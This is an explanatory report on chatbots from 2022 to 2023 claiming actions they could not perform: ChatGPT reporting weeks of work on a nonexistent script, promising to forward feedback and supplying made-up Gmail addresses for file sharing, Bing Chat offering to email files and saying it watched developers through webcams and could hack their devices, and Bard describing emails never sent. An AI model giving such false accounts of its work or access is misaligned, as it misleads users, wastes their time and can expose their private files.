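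The browser displayed the websites it visited and cited them in its replies, so that users could check the answers. If a site's rules barred automated visits, a "click failed" message might appear. Willison tried the test version on one of his own blog posts, published on 4 April. The screen showed that ChatGPT had finished browsing and clicked on the article, and a summary followed. An update on 24 May let users click into the searches ChatGPT was making.

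This record let users check whether ChatGPT had opened a page. Before, a real summary and an invented one would have looked alike. The record did not guarantee that a summary was accurate, and Lazzaro warned that users would still have to check both the claims and the sources.

Riehl's conversation took place nine days before OpenAI began offering browsing to all paying subscribers. He had bought a subscription on the day of the conversation, but the version of ChatGPT he used had no internet connection.

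OpenAI withdrew the browser on 3 July because ChatGPT sometimes supplied the full text of a page when a user asked for it, not because of invented summaries. OpenAI said it wanted to "do right by content owners", in a statement quoted in Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s Bing browsing feature disabled over paywall flaw*.

Browsing returned on 27 September. ChatGPT again notified users when it was looking something up and linked to its sources, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT is allowed to browse the internet once again*. On 17 October, OpenAI moved the feature out of beta, though subscribers still had to select it from a menu and free users did not yet have it. OpenAI's release notes for 2023 list no change aimed specifically at stopping ChatGPT from inventing the contents of links.

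In August 2024, Willison changed "can't" to "couldn't" in the title of his article, because ChatGPT had long since gained web access. He warned that other chatbots might still claim to have read pages they could not open.

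## Emails, files and reminders that never arrived

On 28 June 2023, a user reported on Microsoft's community forum that Bing Chat had offered to email them a PowerPoint presentation, which never arrived. This is the clearest dated report of a consumer chatbot offering to email a file, although the user described the conversation from memory and did not post it. For ChatGPT, the evidence from these years is one published transcript and a handful of short forum posts. Several of the posts may be about the Playground, OpenAI's web page for developers, rather than ChatGPT.

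### A presentation by email, then by Google Drive

bwardmaf (2023), in *Bing chat says it can email files, but they never arrive*, described working in creative mode, a Bing Chat setting for more imaginative replies. Bing Chat had helped to make a presentation "complete with graphics" and then offered to email the PowerPoint file. Nothing came, even after the user tried a couple of addresses. Bing Chat next said it could send the file to the user's Google Drive, and that failed too. The user asked the forum whether Bing was "hallucinating that it has this feature" and, if the feature was real, what would make it work.

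Bing Chat could do part of this. By June it could write the text of slides and generate images, and both appeared in the conversation. But Microsoft had not announced any tool for building a PowerPoint file, sending email or writing to Google Drive, so there was probably no file to send. The offer of Google Drive dealt only with delivery and presupposed that the file existed.

One failed offer could easily lead to another. No mail server was involved to return an error, so the only sign of failure was the user's complaint. The model predicted its next reply from the conversation so far, which included that complaint and Bing Chat's earlier statement that it could email the file. When someone writes that an attachment hasn't arrived, a likely reply is to suggest another way of sending it. Admitting that there had never been a file would have contradicted much of the conversation. This is a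 reconstruction, because bwardmaf did not quote Bing Chat's replies. Bing Chat may have claimed that it had sent the emails, or only that it could.

A second user, shawn_murphy, replied with a similar story, also from creative mode. Bing Chat said it had made a song from an audio file the user had uploaded. It repeatedly said it was posting a link, but the link was never clickable. When the user asked for the full address, Bing Chat gave one that led to a notice that the domain name was for sale. Microsoft had not by then announced any Bing Chat feature that accepted audio files, so Bing Chat may also have acknowledged an upload it never received.

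The dead web address is better evidence of a false claim than an empty inbox, because a domain that is up for sale is not hosting a newly made song.

Nobody from Microsoft answered in the thread. The only reply was the story about the song, so bwardmaf never learned there whether the feature existed.

### What the system prompt covered

Microsoft had foreseen requests of this kind. Bing Chat's system prompt was public by 9 February 2023, two days after the launch, when Willison (2023) quoted part of it. BGR reported that Microsoft confirmed the prompt's rules were genuine and called them "part of an evolving list of controls". *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv* (McGregor, 2023) lists nearly forty of the rules, which refer to the chatbot as Sydney, an internal code name.

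One rule was that Sydney's "action is limited to the chatbox". Another covered the short messages that Bing Chat suggested the user might send next, which appeared after each of its replies. It barred suggestions for tasks "that Sydney cannot perform", such as booking a flight or sending an email.

Under the email rule, after writing a cover letter, Bing Chat should not suggest "Send an email to the employer" as the user's next message. The rule does not cover Bing Chat's own reply, which could still end with "Shall I email this to you?" It also gives no guidance on what to write if the user asks for an email. However, the rule did put in the prompt the fact that Sydney cannot send emails.

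The line about the chatbox is broader, and a person would probably think it excluded both email and Google Drive. But it doesn't specify what the chatbot should or shouldn't write. DeepMind's rule for Sparrow was more direct because it prohibited the claim itself.

But the gap in the email rule cannot explain the song. A separate rule barred Sydney from producing links that were not in its search results, and inventing a download address for the song broke it.

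All this assumes that Sydney's February rules still applied in June. At least one of them, that the chatbox did not support images, was out of date by then because Microsoft had added image generation in March. Microsoft may also have rewritten the rules on email and links.

### Why an instruction can fail

A system prompt is more text for the model to continue, and McGregor argued that its contents are not "rules" in the human sense. The chatbot weighs them against the rest of the conversation. To demonstrate this, McGregor asked ChatGPT never to reply with "two bits", and ChatGPT agreed. When McGregor then typed "Shave and a haircut", the first half of a well-known musical joke, ChatGPT replied with "two bits" and then apologised.

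An instruction changes the probabilities of the possible next words but does not normally reduce any of them to zero. As an invented example, suppose an instruction cuts from 20% to 2% the chance that a reply contains a false offer to email something. If a conversation has ten replies where such an offer might come up, and the chance is the same each time, the instruction lowers the probability of at least one false offer from about 89% to about 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰). In practice the chance would not stay the same, because an offer becomes part of the conversation and makes further offers more likely.

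Bing Chat could also repeat its limits accurately. McGregor reproduced part of a February 2023 conversation in which Kevin Roose, a New York Times journalist, asked Bing Chat what new ability it would like. Bing Chat answered that it would like to see images and videos. It added, in almost the same words as its system prompt, that it could not include images in its replies because the chatbox didn't support them.

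Roose had asked what Bing Chat could do, so the rule was an obvious source for the answer. bwardmaf was in the middle of a task, and the natural next step was to hand over the result. The difference fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that models often attempt tasks they can identify as infeasible when asked. But the two conversations took place four months apart, probably with different versions of Bing Chat, so the comparison is only suggestive.

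### ChatGPT promises to pass on feedback

The best record of ChatGPT making a promise it could not keep comes from a lawyer. In *Either ChatGPT-4 just Hallucinated on me again*, Losey (2023) published part of a conversation with GPT-4 on 31 May 2023. Losey named the version of ChatGPT and the plugin in use, WebPilot, which reads web pages.

Losey wanted a summary of 2,500 to 3,500 words, spread over several replies if necessary, but ChatGPT kept giving a shorter one in a single reply. Losey asked what had gone wrong and told it not to bother apologising. ChatGPT apologised, blamed the limits of the system and promised, unprompted, to pass the feedback to "the relevant team". When Losey's next message asked it to pass a complaint along "if possible", ChatGPT repeated the promise in nearly the same words.

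A plugin for reading web pages could not forward a complaint to OpenAI's staff. Users could send feedback themselves with the thumbs-down button beside a reply. An OpenAI employee might conceivably have come across the conversation later, but not because ChatGPT had forwarded it.

Losey suspected that the promise was false and compared it to the way people try to end "pesky questions". Losey also explained that the model was only generating likely next words. There was no good way to check the promise, because feedback sent to an unnamed team, unlike a file emailed to the user, leaves nothing for the user to look for.

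ChatGPT also told Losey that OpenAI had removed the option of typing "continue" to extend an answer, probably to "streamline the user experience". Losey doubted this too, and could not tell whether the option had really been removed or ChatGPT had made up both the change and the reason.

A notice at the bottom of the chat screen warned that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts", but did not mention false statements about ChatGPT's own actions. Losey doubted that OpenAI would offer an explanation, and the article includes none.

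### A film script at 123 Main Street

In the forum thread *Playground chat question*, last active on 13 January 2023, a user described asking a chatbot for a film script and receiving progress updates over several weeks. The chatbot then said that the script was complete and that the user could have it by email or collect it in person at "123 Main Street Anytown", a placeholder address. The user could see that the address was not real and had received no emails, but still asked whether the email feature worked.

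Someone replied that ChatGPT was not connected to the internet and could give incorrect answers, and recommended the thumbs-down button. The reply reads like an official help page, though it is unclear whether the writer worked for OpenAI. It did not explain that ChatGPT had never done the weeks of work it reported, and the user then asked whether this meant the script did not exist and whether there was any way to get the PDF.

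Dent, the forum member who had pointed another user to the ELIZA effect, replied, "There is no script." ChatGPT had done no work between messages and had generated each progress report the same way as any other reply.

The wait was also unnecessary, because the chatbot could have started writing scenes in its first reply. Dent thought a user could produce a whole screenplay with one of OpenAI's developer models, but only by doing much of the work through trial and error, editing and repeated summaries of the story so far. The summaries would be needed because the model could process only a limited amount of text at once.

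### ChatGPT or the Playground?

On the same day, Dent answered another user, who had asked for an Excel spreadsheet to be sent to three email addresses and received nothing. This report, the one about the film script, and the two complaints already mentioned in connection with GPT-3 were all posted on forums in the six weeks after ChatGPT's launch. The table lists these four reports alongside Losey's transcript.

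| Source | Date or last activity | What never arrived | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| *I have been unable to receive any emails from openAI* | 20 December 2022 | A project, after more than 20 requests | Unclear: the user named only OpenAI, and a reply assumed GPT-3 |
| *I don’t receive emails from the OpenAI playground* | 8 January 2023 | Emails that the chatbot said it was sending | Playground, according to the user |
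| *Playground chat question* | 13 January 2023 | A film script | Unclear: the title names the Playground, the replies ChatGPT |
| Dent's reply about a spreadsheet | 13 January 2023 | An Excel file | Unclear |
| Losey | 31 May 2023 | Any sign that feedback had reached OpenAI | ChatGPT, using GPT-4 with a plugin |

The film script and spreadsheet threads appear under "API", the forum's label for developer products, but they may still be about ChatGPT. Judging by the forum's thread numbers, OpenAI's *About the ChatGPT category*, which introduces a separate section for ChatGPT, came later. In January 2023, someone with a question about ChatGPT probably had no better place to post it. Newcomers may also have used the word "Playground" loosely.

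Neither ChatGPT nor the Playground had an email tool, so the claims were false in both. Which product made them still matters for explaining them, because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT as a conversational assistant and could place its own instructions before the conversation, while Playground users normally supplied any instructions themselves. None of the four forum reports proves that ChatGPT promised an email in its first weeks, although the one about the film script is a likely case.

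OpenAI's silence in these threads is also hard to interpret, because the company may not have seen the complaints. Forum members told newcomers that its staff did not actively read the forum.

### An address for sharing files

Other forum users did name ChatGPT, and they described something more dangerous than a missing email. One user gave ChatGPT the location of a file on a computer. ChatGPT correctly replied that it could not open local files and suggested Google Drive instead. When the user shared a Drive link, ChatGPT explained how to grant it permission and supplied a Gmail address to add as a viewer. In another thread, a user was about to send valuable source code to an address ChatGPT had supplied, until other members warned against it.

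Both threads probably date from after mid-February 2023, because their thread numbers are higher than that of *Can CHATGPT have access to and read shared documentation* (2023), which contains messages from 13 February.

ChatGPT had no Gmail account, and the addresses it gave users for sharing files were made up. Forum members suspected, without proof, that someone had registered one of these addresses to collect files from trusting users. Even without a scam, a made-up address may already belong to a stranger, who then gets access to any private file a user shares with it.

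One user reported that ChatGPT had read all the data in a shared spreadsheet. Another user replied that this was a hallucination. ChatGPT could have guessed the contents from the conversation, much as it invented articles from the words in a web address, but this can't be checked because the first user posted neither the spreadsheet nor ChatGPT's response.

As in Willison's experiment with a Google Doc, ChatGPT had followed a truthful refusal with a suggestion that could not work.

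### Reminders

ChatGPT's claims to have set reminders in 2022 and 2023 are poorly documented. The clearest early example comes from a different product, GPT-3, which promised to email a reminder about a cryptocurrency interview. No comparable dated report exists for ChatGPT, so any estimate of how often it made such promises would be a guess. Any such claim would have been false, because OpenAI only began introducing scheduled tasks in January 2025 (Willison, 2025, *ChatGPT reveals the system prompt for ChatGPT Tasks*).

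The lack of reports does not show that ChatGPT seldom made such promises. People ask for reminders about things they expect to forget. Someone who forgets an appointment may also forget asking for the reminder, and someone who remembers it has little reason to complain.

### Why promises are hard to catch

A user can check right away whether a chatbot has saved a file, but if it promises to send one by Thursday, the user has to wait until Thursday and remember to check. Even then, a slow server, a spam filter or a mistyped address could explain the missed deadline. People waiting for emails checked their junk folders and tried other addresses, which could help only if the chatbot was able to send email.

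Asking about the delay can make matters worse. In a later thread, *All Download links given by ChatGPT NOT working*, ChatGPT gave one user a dead link, then offered to email it, then asked for a few more days. It also gave an estimate of "30–45 minutes tops". bwardmaf had described a similar sequence. Each new deadline delayed the point when the user could be sure nothing was coming. Another person in the thread lost three days to a series of dead Dropbox and Google Drive links.

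A chatbot's broken promises can do the most harm to people who rely on it to keep track of their work, because they are the least able to check whether it delivered. In *ChatGPT promises to come back but never does*, also from a later period, a user who relied on ChatGPT to make up for personal difficulties reported, as a rough estimate, more than 1,000 broken promises to return with finished work. This user tended to lose track of what was due and sometimes noticed weeks later that it had never come.

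False claims can also waste more time when the project is larger. PC Gamer's *I have been fooled* described a Reddit user who had worked with ChatGPT for over two weeks on an illustrated children's book, then asked how to download the 487 MB file, which did not exist. The book retold Indian myths, and the user had put about ten weeks into the text before relying on ChatGPT to polish and illustrate it. A false claim to have sent an email might have wasted a few minutes, but this user lost weeks believing that work was under way, when they could have looked for an illustrator or a program able to produce the file.

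OpenAI now advises people to try an action instead of asking whether ChatGPT "has access" to a feature. According to OpenAI's *How to ask ChatGPT about its features*, ChatGPT's statements about its own access are not real-time diagnostics. Trying the action works well for something like saving a note, where the result should appear at once. If ChatGPT has only promised to do the work, however, the attempt may produce just another message saying that the work has begun, so it is better to ask for the first page, slide or spreadsheet row in the next reply.

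## Bing Chat says it watched people through webcams

On 15 February 2023, eight days after Bing Chat's launch, the technology news site The Verge published *Microsoft’s Bing is an emotionally manipulative liar, and people love it*. The article described a conversation in which Bing Chat told a member of the site's staff that it had watched Microsoft developers through their laptop webcams. This case is better documented than the missing emails because The Verge held the conversation itself and published parts of it. The staff member had asked for gossip, but many people who repeated the claim left that out.

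### The conversation

The Verge quoted one passage at length and showed more in screenshots. Other outlets quoted different lines. Together, these excerpts convey the gist of the conversation but are not a full transcript.

Tangermann wrote in *Bing AI Claims It Spied on Microsoft Employees Through Their Webcams* that the tester had asked for a "juicy story". *Bing Unbound*, a roundup of the chatbot's early behaviour, described this as a request for inside gossip about Microsoft.

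TweakTown's *AI threatens revenge by exposing personal information to ruin a reputation* gives the closest thing to a turn-by-turn account. The user asked whether Bing Chat could watch developers through their webcams. It replied that it could, and that it had done so "a few times" when it was "curious or bored". The user then asked whether it had ever seen something it wasn't supposed to see. TweakTown attributed this conversation to the philosopher Toby Ord. This is probably a mistake, since the answer matches the one other outlets credited to The Verge's tester. If TweakTown reported the questions correctly, the user may have mentioned webcams first.

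In The Daily Wire's version, Bing Chat answered that it had seen one developer solve a problem by talking to a rubber duck, and others argue, flirt, complain about their bosses, play games or sleep. It also hinted at "intimate things", such as kissing.

In the passage that The Verge quoted, Bing Chat wrote of the webcams that it "could turn them on and off, and adjust their settings". It also said it could get past the developers' security and hack their devices without anyone noticing. Bing Chat used the past tense for both claims, but it said that it had watched people and only that it had been able to hack the devices.

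The same day, Nathan Edwards, The Verge's reviews editor, posted an even stranger story in which Bing Chat spied on a developer, fell in love with them and then committed murder. *Sydney (Microsoft)*, an online encyclopedia article, quotes one of the posts, which begins "I pushed again". Edwards wrote that Bing's "safety check" had removed the answer from the screen, but that a screen recording had captured it. The recording makes a faked image less likely, and the words "I pushed again" show that this story also followed repeated prompting. The Verge did not name the staff member in the webcam conversation, so Edwards may have been describing the same conversation or a second one.

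### Why Bing Chat could not have watched anyone

Axios' *Bing chatbot's freakouts show AI's wild side* (2023) reported the webcam claim and added, "It almost certainly can't do this." Bing Chat could search Microsoft's index and, in the Edge sidebar, read the page a user had open, but neither tool operated a camera.

For the story to be true, Bing Chat would also have had to look around when it was bored, but it did nothing between replies. Even if an earlier version had received pictures from a webcam, the version the tester used would have needed a record of them, and Bing Chat did not even keep its previous conversations with users.

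The tester could not inspect the developers' laptops for traces, and in the story the developers had noticed nothing, so a lack of evidence would not disprove the story. The case against the claim rests on how the product worked.

Bing Chat's later statements are no better evidence than its confession. It called a news report of its claims a "smear campaign", and when The Verge asked it about being described as "unhinged", it replied that the conversations were "isolated incidents". Bing Chat could also search for news about itself, so articles about the webcam claim could become part of the text it used to predict its next reply. If it had repeated the claim a week later, it might only have been reflecting the press coverage.

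### What the retellings left out

The Verge told readers that the user had been steering the chatbot, but not until several paragraphs after the quotation, and the article's text does not mention a request for a juicy story. James Vincent, who wrote the article, also shared the exchange on Twitter, introducing it with the question "how unhinged is Bing?" His post, which Know Your Meme reproduced, did not mention the request either.

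The Daily Wire and Uproxx's *Bing’s New AI Chatbot Is Apparently Gaslighting Users* also left out the request. Uproxx's full headline added that the chatbot was apparently spying on Microsoft employees, so readers could reasonably have thought the spying was in doubt but possible. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, was more careful, describing the exchange as "clearly primed a bunch" in *AI #1* (Mowshowitz, 2023), a roundup of that week's events.

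Some versions were also vague about who had been watched. Dazed's *Who hurt you, AI Bing?* (2023) began by saying that Bing had admitted to "spying on people through their webcams", which could include its users. The article later identified these people as Microsoft developers. There appears to be no reliable report of Bing Chat claiming to watch the person it was talking to.

Bing Chat made other impossible claims about its users. According to *Sydney (Microsoft)*, it told the philosopher Seth Lazar "I can hack you". Bing Chat had no tool for hacking anyone, but the quoted claim did not mention a webcam. Someone who read about both conversations in the same week could easily have combined them.

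### Science fiction and leading questions

The Verge attributed the exchange to the model's training text and the user's behaviour. The text came from the open web and included science fiction about rogue AI and "moody teenage blog posts". The Verge argued that when a user steers the conversation towards a certain outcome, the chatbot follows the familiar plots of such stories.

Next-word prediction could explain Bing Chat's answers. Microsoft's system prompt identified the speaker as the chat mode of Bing. The request for a juicy story made gossip a likely continuation, and the question about webcams gave the story a subject. In text written before 2023, when someone asks an AI whether it secretly watched its makers, the AI is probably a fictional character, and answering "no" would end the story. Once Bing Chat had answered yes, that answer became part of the conversation, and the user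 then asked what it had seen.

The details support this account. Programmers do explain faulty code to a rubber duck, because saying each step aloud helps them find the mistake. The habit is a common joke online, so Bing Chat could have written about it without seeing any developers. Bing Chat also gave stock material in response to another request for inside information about Microsoft. When the journalist Kevin Roose asked for the names of junior employees who had worked on it, it offered Alice Smith, Bob Jones and Carol Lee, according to Mowshowitz. Alice, Bob and Carol are the usual placeholder names in explanations of cryptography.

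The passage about hacking also grew by repetition. It moved from the webcams to the developers' "security", "privacy" and "consent", then to their devices, systems and networks, and ended with "I could do whatever I wanted". Mowshowitz noticed the same pattern of theme and variation in Roose's transcript. A language model tends to continue a pattern already in the text, so a list of powers is likely to keep growing. Some of the escalation may therefore have come from the repeated sentence pattern, without further prompting from the user.

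There is stronger evidence that the tester steered Bing Chat into the webcam story than that the chatbot drew it from science fiction in its training text. The tester's requests were in the conversation, and the replies matched them closely. Outsiders could not inspect the training text, and the flirting and complaints about bosses sound more like workplace gossip than like a rogue AI. The Verge did not test either explanation. A tester could have asked about webcams in a new conversation without first requesting gossip, or requested gossip without mentioning webcams, and repeated each version many times. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison, and it would soon have become difficult because Microsoft kept changing the chatbot.

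### Can a story told on request be a false claim?

If a user asks a chatbot for a short story about an AI that spies on its makers, the story contains no impossible-action claim, even if it is in the first person, because it is understood to be fiction. Similarly, a novelist who writes "I robbed the bank" in a character's voice has not confessed to anything. On this view, Bing Chat gave the tester what they asked for, and the only false claims were in the retellings.

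But "juicy story" is ambiguous. Someone who asks a colleague for a juicy story about the office wants something that happened, or at least something the colleague will present as true. The question of whether Bing Chat could watch developers also concerned a real product and real people, and the honest answer was no.

Bing Chat's wording gave readers little help in judging whether the webcam claim was true. In Roose's conversation, it listed destructive acts that "might, hypothetically" satisfy a darker version of itself, which signalled that none of them had taken place. The quoted passage about the webcams has no such signal. Bing Chat wrote "I had access to their webcams" as if reporting a fact.

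The claim was also more misleading coming from Bing Chat than it would have been from a program sold as a storytelling game. Microsoft presented Bing Chat as a way to search the web, and one of the hidden rules reproduced by the AI Incident Database required it to reference factual statements to search results, so a user who asked about Microsoft had some reason to expect factual information. The journalist Benj Edwards, whom Willison (2023) quoted the day after The Verge's report, called it "deeply unethical" to give a "superhuman liar" the authority of a trillion-dollar company. Nobody has shown the intention that "liar" implies, but his point about authority does not depend on it.

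The Hindu's *Microsoft Bing AI chatbot’s beta testers get disturbing replies and accusations* quoted Microsoft's warning on the Bing website that results could be inaccurate "based on the web content summarized". This would prepare users for an error copied from a bad web page, but not for an invented account of the chatbot's own past.

The exchange is best treated as a borderline case. Bing Chat's statements fit the definition of an impossible-action claim, and nothing in the quoted lines marks them as fiction. But the tester was looking for a sensational answer and probably did not believe it. The exchange shows that a user could get Bing Chat to make such a claim, but it is very weak evidence of how often Bing Chat would do so for someone who only wanted to search the web. On that question, it should carry less weight than the offer to email a PowerPoint file, which came up during ordinary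 work.

### Microsoft's response

Caitlin Roulston, Microsoft's director of communications, gave the company's first response in a statement published in The Verge's article. Without mentioning webcams, Roulston said that the preview could give "unexpected or inaccurate answers" for reasons such as "the length or context of the conversation", and that Microsoft was adjusting the replies.

Microsoft gave a fuller account in a blog post, *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*, which Dazed dated to 15 February as well. The post said that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could prompt or provoke it into replies outside its "designed tone". Microsoft gave two reasons:

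- A very long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering.
- The model sometimes reflected the tone of the user's messages, which could lead to a style that Microsoft had not intended.

Microsoft added that the second problem took "a lot of prompting", so most people would not encounter it. The company was considering a tool for starting a conversation over and more control for users. It also admitted in the post that it had not fully foreseen people using the chatbot for "social entertainment". It listed sending email among users' requests for future features, which confirms that Bing Chat could not send email in February.

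Microsoft limited users to 5 turns per session and 50 per day on 17 February, according to OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023). Microsoft's announcement, *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*, defined a turn as one user question and one reply. After five turns, the user had to start a new topic, and Bing Chat cleared the earlier conversation so that the model would not "get confused". Microsoft said that most people found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

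Many users wanted longer conversations back. Tom's Hardware reported in *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back* that Microsoft raised the limits the following Tuesday, 21 February, to 6 turns per session and 60 per day. In *The new Bing and Edge - Increasing Limits on Chat Sessions*, Microsoft said it had introduced the cap because of "a handful of cases" and would not typically have found such long chats in internal testing. It also announced a test of a tone setting, which became the choice between Precise, Balanced and Creative.

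Microsoft soon raised the limits further. Windows Central's *Bing Chat limits have been raised to 10 chats per session* reported a daily limit of 120 in March, and the same site's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day* reported the next increase. Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat’s session limit* reported limits of 20 per session and 200 per day. By 2 June the limits were 30 and 300, so a session could again be twice as long as those in which Microsoft had reported trouble.

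Microsoft seems to have restricted topics as well. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Bing AI ends chat when prompted about ‘feelings’* found that Bing Chat stopped responding after prompts that mentioned "feelings" or its code name, "Sydney". This could happen however short the conversation was.

### Do length and tone explain the webcam story?

The conversation's length is a poor explanation for the core of the story. The Verge did not say how many messages the conversation contained, so it may have been long. But a request for gossip, a question about webcams and a question about what the chatbot saw take only three turns, two fewer than the new cap allowed. A user who failed to get a good story could also start again, with up to ten five-turn conversations a day.

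According to TweakTown, the user asked whether Bing Chat could watch developers and what it had seen. Bing Chat answered both questions directly, so confusion about which question to answer does not explain its false answers either.

Microsoft's figures also suggest that length alone did not cause such replies. A conversation of 50 messages contains about 25 questions if the count includes Bing Chat's replies, and more if it doesn't. At least 1% of conversations therefore went well past 15 questions, yet Microsoft described only a handful of problem cases. The company had an interest in making the problem sound small, but even if there were many more cases, nothing notable would have happened in many long conversations.

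The length of the conversation may still have made the story worse, because a chatbot that has already described itself as a spy is more likely to keep doing so. Edwards's "I pushed again" suggests this kind of build-up, which has less opportunity to happen in a short session.

Microsoft's second reason, tone, explains more. The tester wrote like someone who wanted gossip, and Bing Chat replied in the same tone. But tone doesn't explain why the reply was false, since Bing Chat could have joked about the question and still said that it had no access to any cameras. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, made a similar objection to Microsoft's account of Bing Chat's failures in general. In comments to the Associated Press that Mowshowitz quoted, Narayanan called it "disingenuous" to suggest that the failures were "just a matter of tone".

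Roulston's word "context" is closer to an explanation. The request and the leading questions supplied both the subject and the style of the story, and Bing Chat accepted the premise that it might have been watching. The Day's *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you* quoted another computer scientist, Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology, who said it was "human nature to try to break these things", which accounts for the questions. A cap on the number of turns gave users less time to ask them, but it did not give Bing Chat any information about what it could do.

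## Bard's claims about Gmail

Google opened Bard to the public on 21 March 2023. That day the AI researcher Kate Crawford asked it where its dataset came from, and its answer included Gmail. Google publicly denied that Bard was trained on Gmail data. Six months later Google connected Bard to its users' Gmail accounts, and reviewers soon found that it described emails that did not exist. The evidence for the first exchange is a single screenshot, but it is well documented for one because Crawford posted it herself and Google replied to her. The later evidence comes from reviewers testing their own inboxes, which outsiders cannot inspect.

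### Crawford's question

Bard listed public collections of text and code, such as Wikipedia, GitHub and Stack Overflow. It also listed data from partner companies and "Google's internal data", which it said included data from Google Search, Gmail and other products. According to AppleInsider, Crawford wrote on Twitter that she assumed this was "flat out wrong", because otherwise Google was "crossing some serious legal boundaries". The official account for Google Workspace, which includes Gmail and Docs, replied that Bard would make mistakes and "is not trained on Gmail data".

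In a longer statement to The Register (2023), Google called the answer an example of a language model presenting false information "confidently and convincingly", and said it did not use personal data from Gmail or other private services "to improve Bard".

Some of Bard's answer was probably right. Bard ran on a version of LaMDA, a Google language model whose training text Google had described in a research paper. Willison (2023), in *Don’t trust AI to talk accurately about itself*, quoted the breakdown: half came from conversations on public forums, an eighth each from programming sites, English Wikipedia and a collection of web text called C4, and the rest from other web pages. This includes the Wikipedia and programming sites that Bard mentioned, but not Gmail. Bard also said that its specific sources were not public, although this breakdown was. Google's paper supports the company's denial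 but does not settle the matter, because it covers LaMDA's pretraining and not any further training Google gave Bard.

Blake Lemoine, a former Google employee who had come to believe that LaMDA was sentient, disputed Google's denial and said that the company had trained Bard on Gmail. Skiff, a rival email provider, made a better argument, which beSpacific excerpted in *Why won’t Google give a straight answer*. Gmail's Smart Compose feature suggests how to finish a sentence, and Google's 2019 paper on it described training on "user-composed emails". Google had therefore trained at least one language model on private messages.

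Willison gave two reasons to think that Google would not have trained Bard on Gmail. Researchers need to read training text to filter it, and Google tightly restricts which employees can read private data. A chatbot might also reveal one person's emails to another. Smart Compose weakens the first reason, since Google had evidently found some way to train on email. The second still holds, because a chatbot that writes long answers to any question has far more chances to leak a secret than a feature that finishes a sentence. The published breakdown and Google's flat denial make it likely that Bard's answer was false, but outsiders could not confirm this.

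### What a model can know about how it was made

Willison mainly argued that Bard's answer should never have counted as evidence about its training. A language model has no mechanism for recognising a question about itself and handling it differently. A system prompt can supply a name and a maker, and Willison gave the example of a leaked line that identified a chatbot as a model trained by OpenAI. The model can continue from that line but still has no access to any record of its training. Once Bard had written "Google's internal data", the names of Google's best-known products were likely to come next, whether or not they were correct.

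The text used to train a model is also written before the model exists, so it cannot describe the finished model. ChatGPT could answer detailed questions about GPT-3 because people had been writing about GPT-3 before ChatGPT's training data ended in September 2021, but that data could not cover OpenAI's newest model.

An exception is any fact about a product that developers put into its system prompt or into the example conversations they use for fine-tuning. The chatbot can repeat such facts, as Bing Chat did with its limit on images. Willison believed that Bard could run searches and expected it to have a much better answer about its dataset within a day or two.

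A chatbot can describe itself accurately if someone has supplied the facts, but the user normally can't see which facts those are. Bard's answer to Crawford would have been equally poor evidence about its training data if it had said that Google did not train it on Gmail.

Unlike Bing Chat when it promised files, Bard made a claim about its own history and training data, not about an errand it had carried out or could carry out. Training a model on Gmail would have been Google's action, and Google had the technical means to do it, so this was not strictly an impossible-action claim. The two kinds of claim probably arise in the same way, however, and both can give users a false idea of what a chatbot has access to. The training claim is harder to check, because users have no missing email or dead link to point to.

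Bard's connection with Google made other answers look authoritative too. Two days after the launch, Li (2023), editor-in-chief of the news site 9to5Google, reminded readers that Bard did not have inside knowledge of unreleased products "just because it's made by Google".

### Bard says it has already shut down

Also on launch day, the interface writer Juan Buis asked Bard how long it would be before Google shut it down. Bard replied that Google had already done so, on 21 March 2023, and had blamed a lack of adoption. Windows Central's *Google Bard says it's 'already shut down' in obvious mistake* traced the claim to a comment on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, where someone had joked that Google would close Bard in a year.

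The joke was a prediction, so it does not explain the date or the reason Bard gave. According to The Verge's *Google and Microsoft’s chatbots are already citing one another* (2023), someone had also used ChatGPT to write fake news coverage of the shutdown. Bard may have taken the details from that coverage or made them up.

Bing Chat then repeated the mistake on 22 March, when it told Tom Warren, an editor at The Verge, that Bard had been shut down and cited a news report about Bard's false answer. Bing Chat had corrected its answer by the time The Verge finished its article.

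Bard's claim that it had been shut down could not have misled users for long, because Bard was still answering questions. But the episode complicates Willison's hope that search would improve what chatbots wrote about themselves. Bing Chat found a relevant article explaining that Bard's claim was wrong, yet repeated the claim anyway. The error came from how the model used the search result, and the same problem appeared in Bard in September, this time with people's private email.

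### Bard gets access to the inbox

Google launched Bard Extensions on 19 September 2023. If a user switched on the Workspace extension, Bard could retrieve information from their Gmail, Docs and Drive, so its claims to have found something in a user's email could now be true. *Bard can now connect to your Google apps and services* (Pinsky, 2023) gives the example of a group trip to the Grand Canyon, for which Bard would get everyone's available dates from Gmail and look up flights and hotels.

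Google did not explain in that announcement how Bard searched an inbox. pnote.eu's *My circus, my monkeys*, a newsletter review from launch week, noted that Bard listed the emails it had used below each answer, and that there were never more than five. It inferred that the model turned the user's question into a Gmail search, received the top five results and wrote an answer from them. If so, Bard could answer a question only if those five emails contained all the information needed.

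Bard handled some questions well. It correctly reported the status of a task that the author knew was in the inbox, drew a map from information in several emails, and gave sensible suggestions when asked which messages needed a follow-up. The author warned, however, that there might be 200 urgent conversations that Bard had not looked at.

### The emails that Roose never sent

Roose tested the extension for The New York Times by asking Bard to analyse all of his Gmail and tell him, "with reasonable certainty", what his biggest psychological issues were. According to AIPressRoom's *Google’s New Gmail Tool Is Hallucinating Emails That Don’t Exist*, a second-hand account of his column, Bard replied that Roose worried about the future and cited an email in which he had supposedly written that he was "stressed about work" and "afraid of failing".

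Roose had not sent that email. Bard had found a newsletter in his inbox about a new biography of Elon Musk, misread a quotation in it, and attributed the words to Roose. It later cited another email he had not written, in which he complained of not being "cut out to be a successful investor". Bard also got airline information wrong and invented a train.

The two emails may have had different causes. The first came from a real message, so Bard's search had found something and Bard had misreported who was speaking. Nobody found a source for the second. Bard may have garbled another newsletter, or it may have made the email up entirely.

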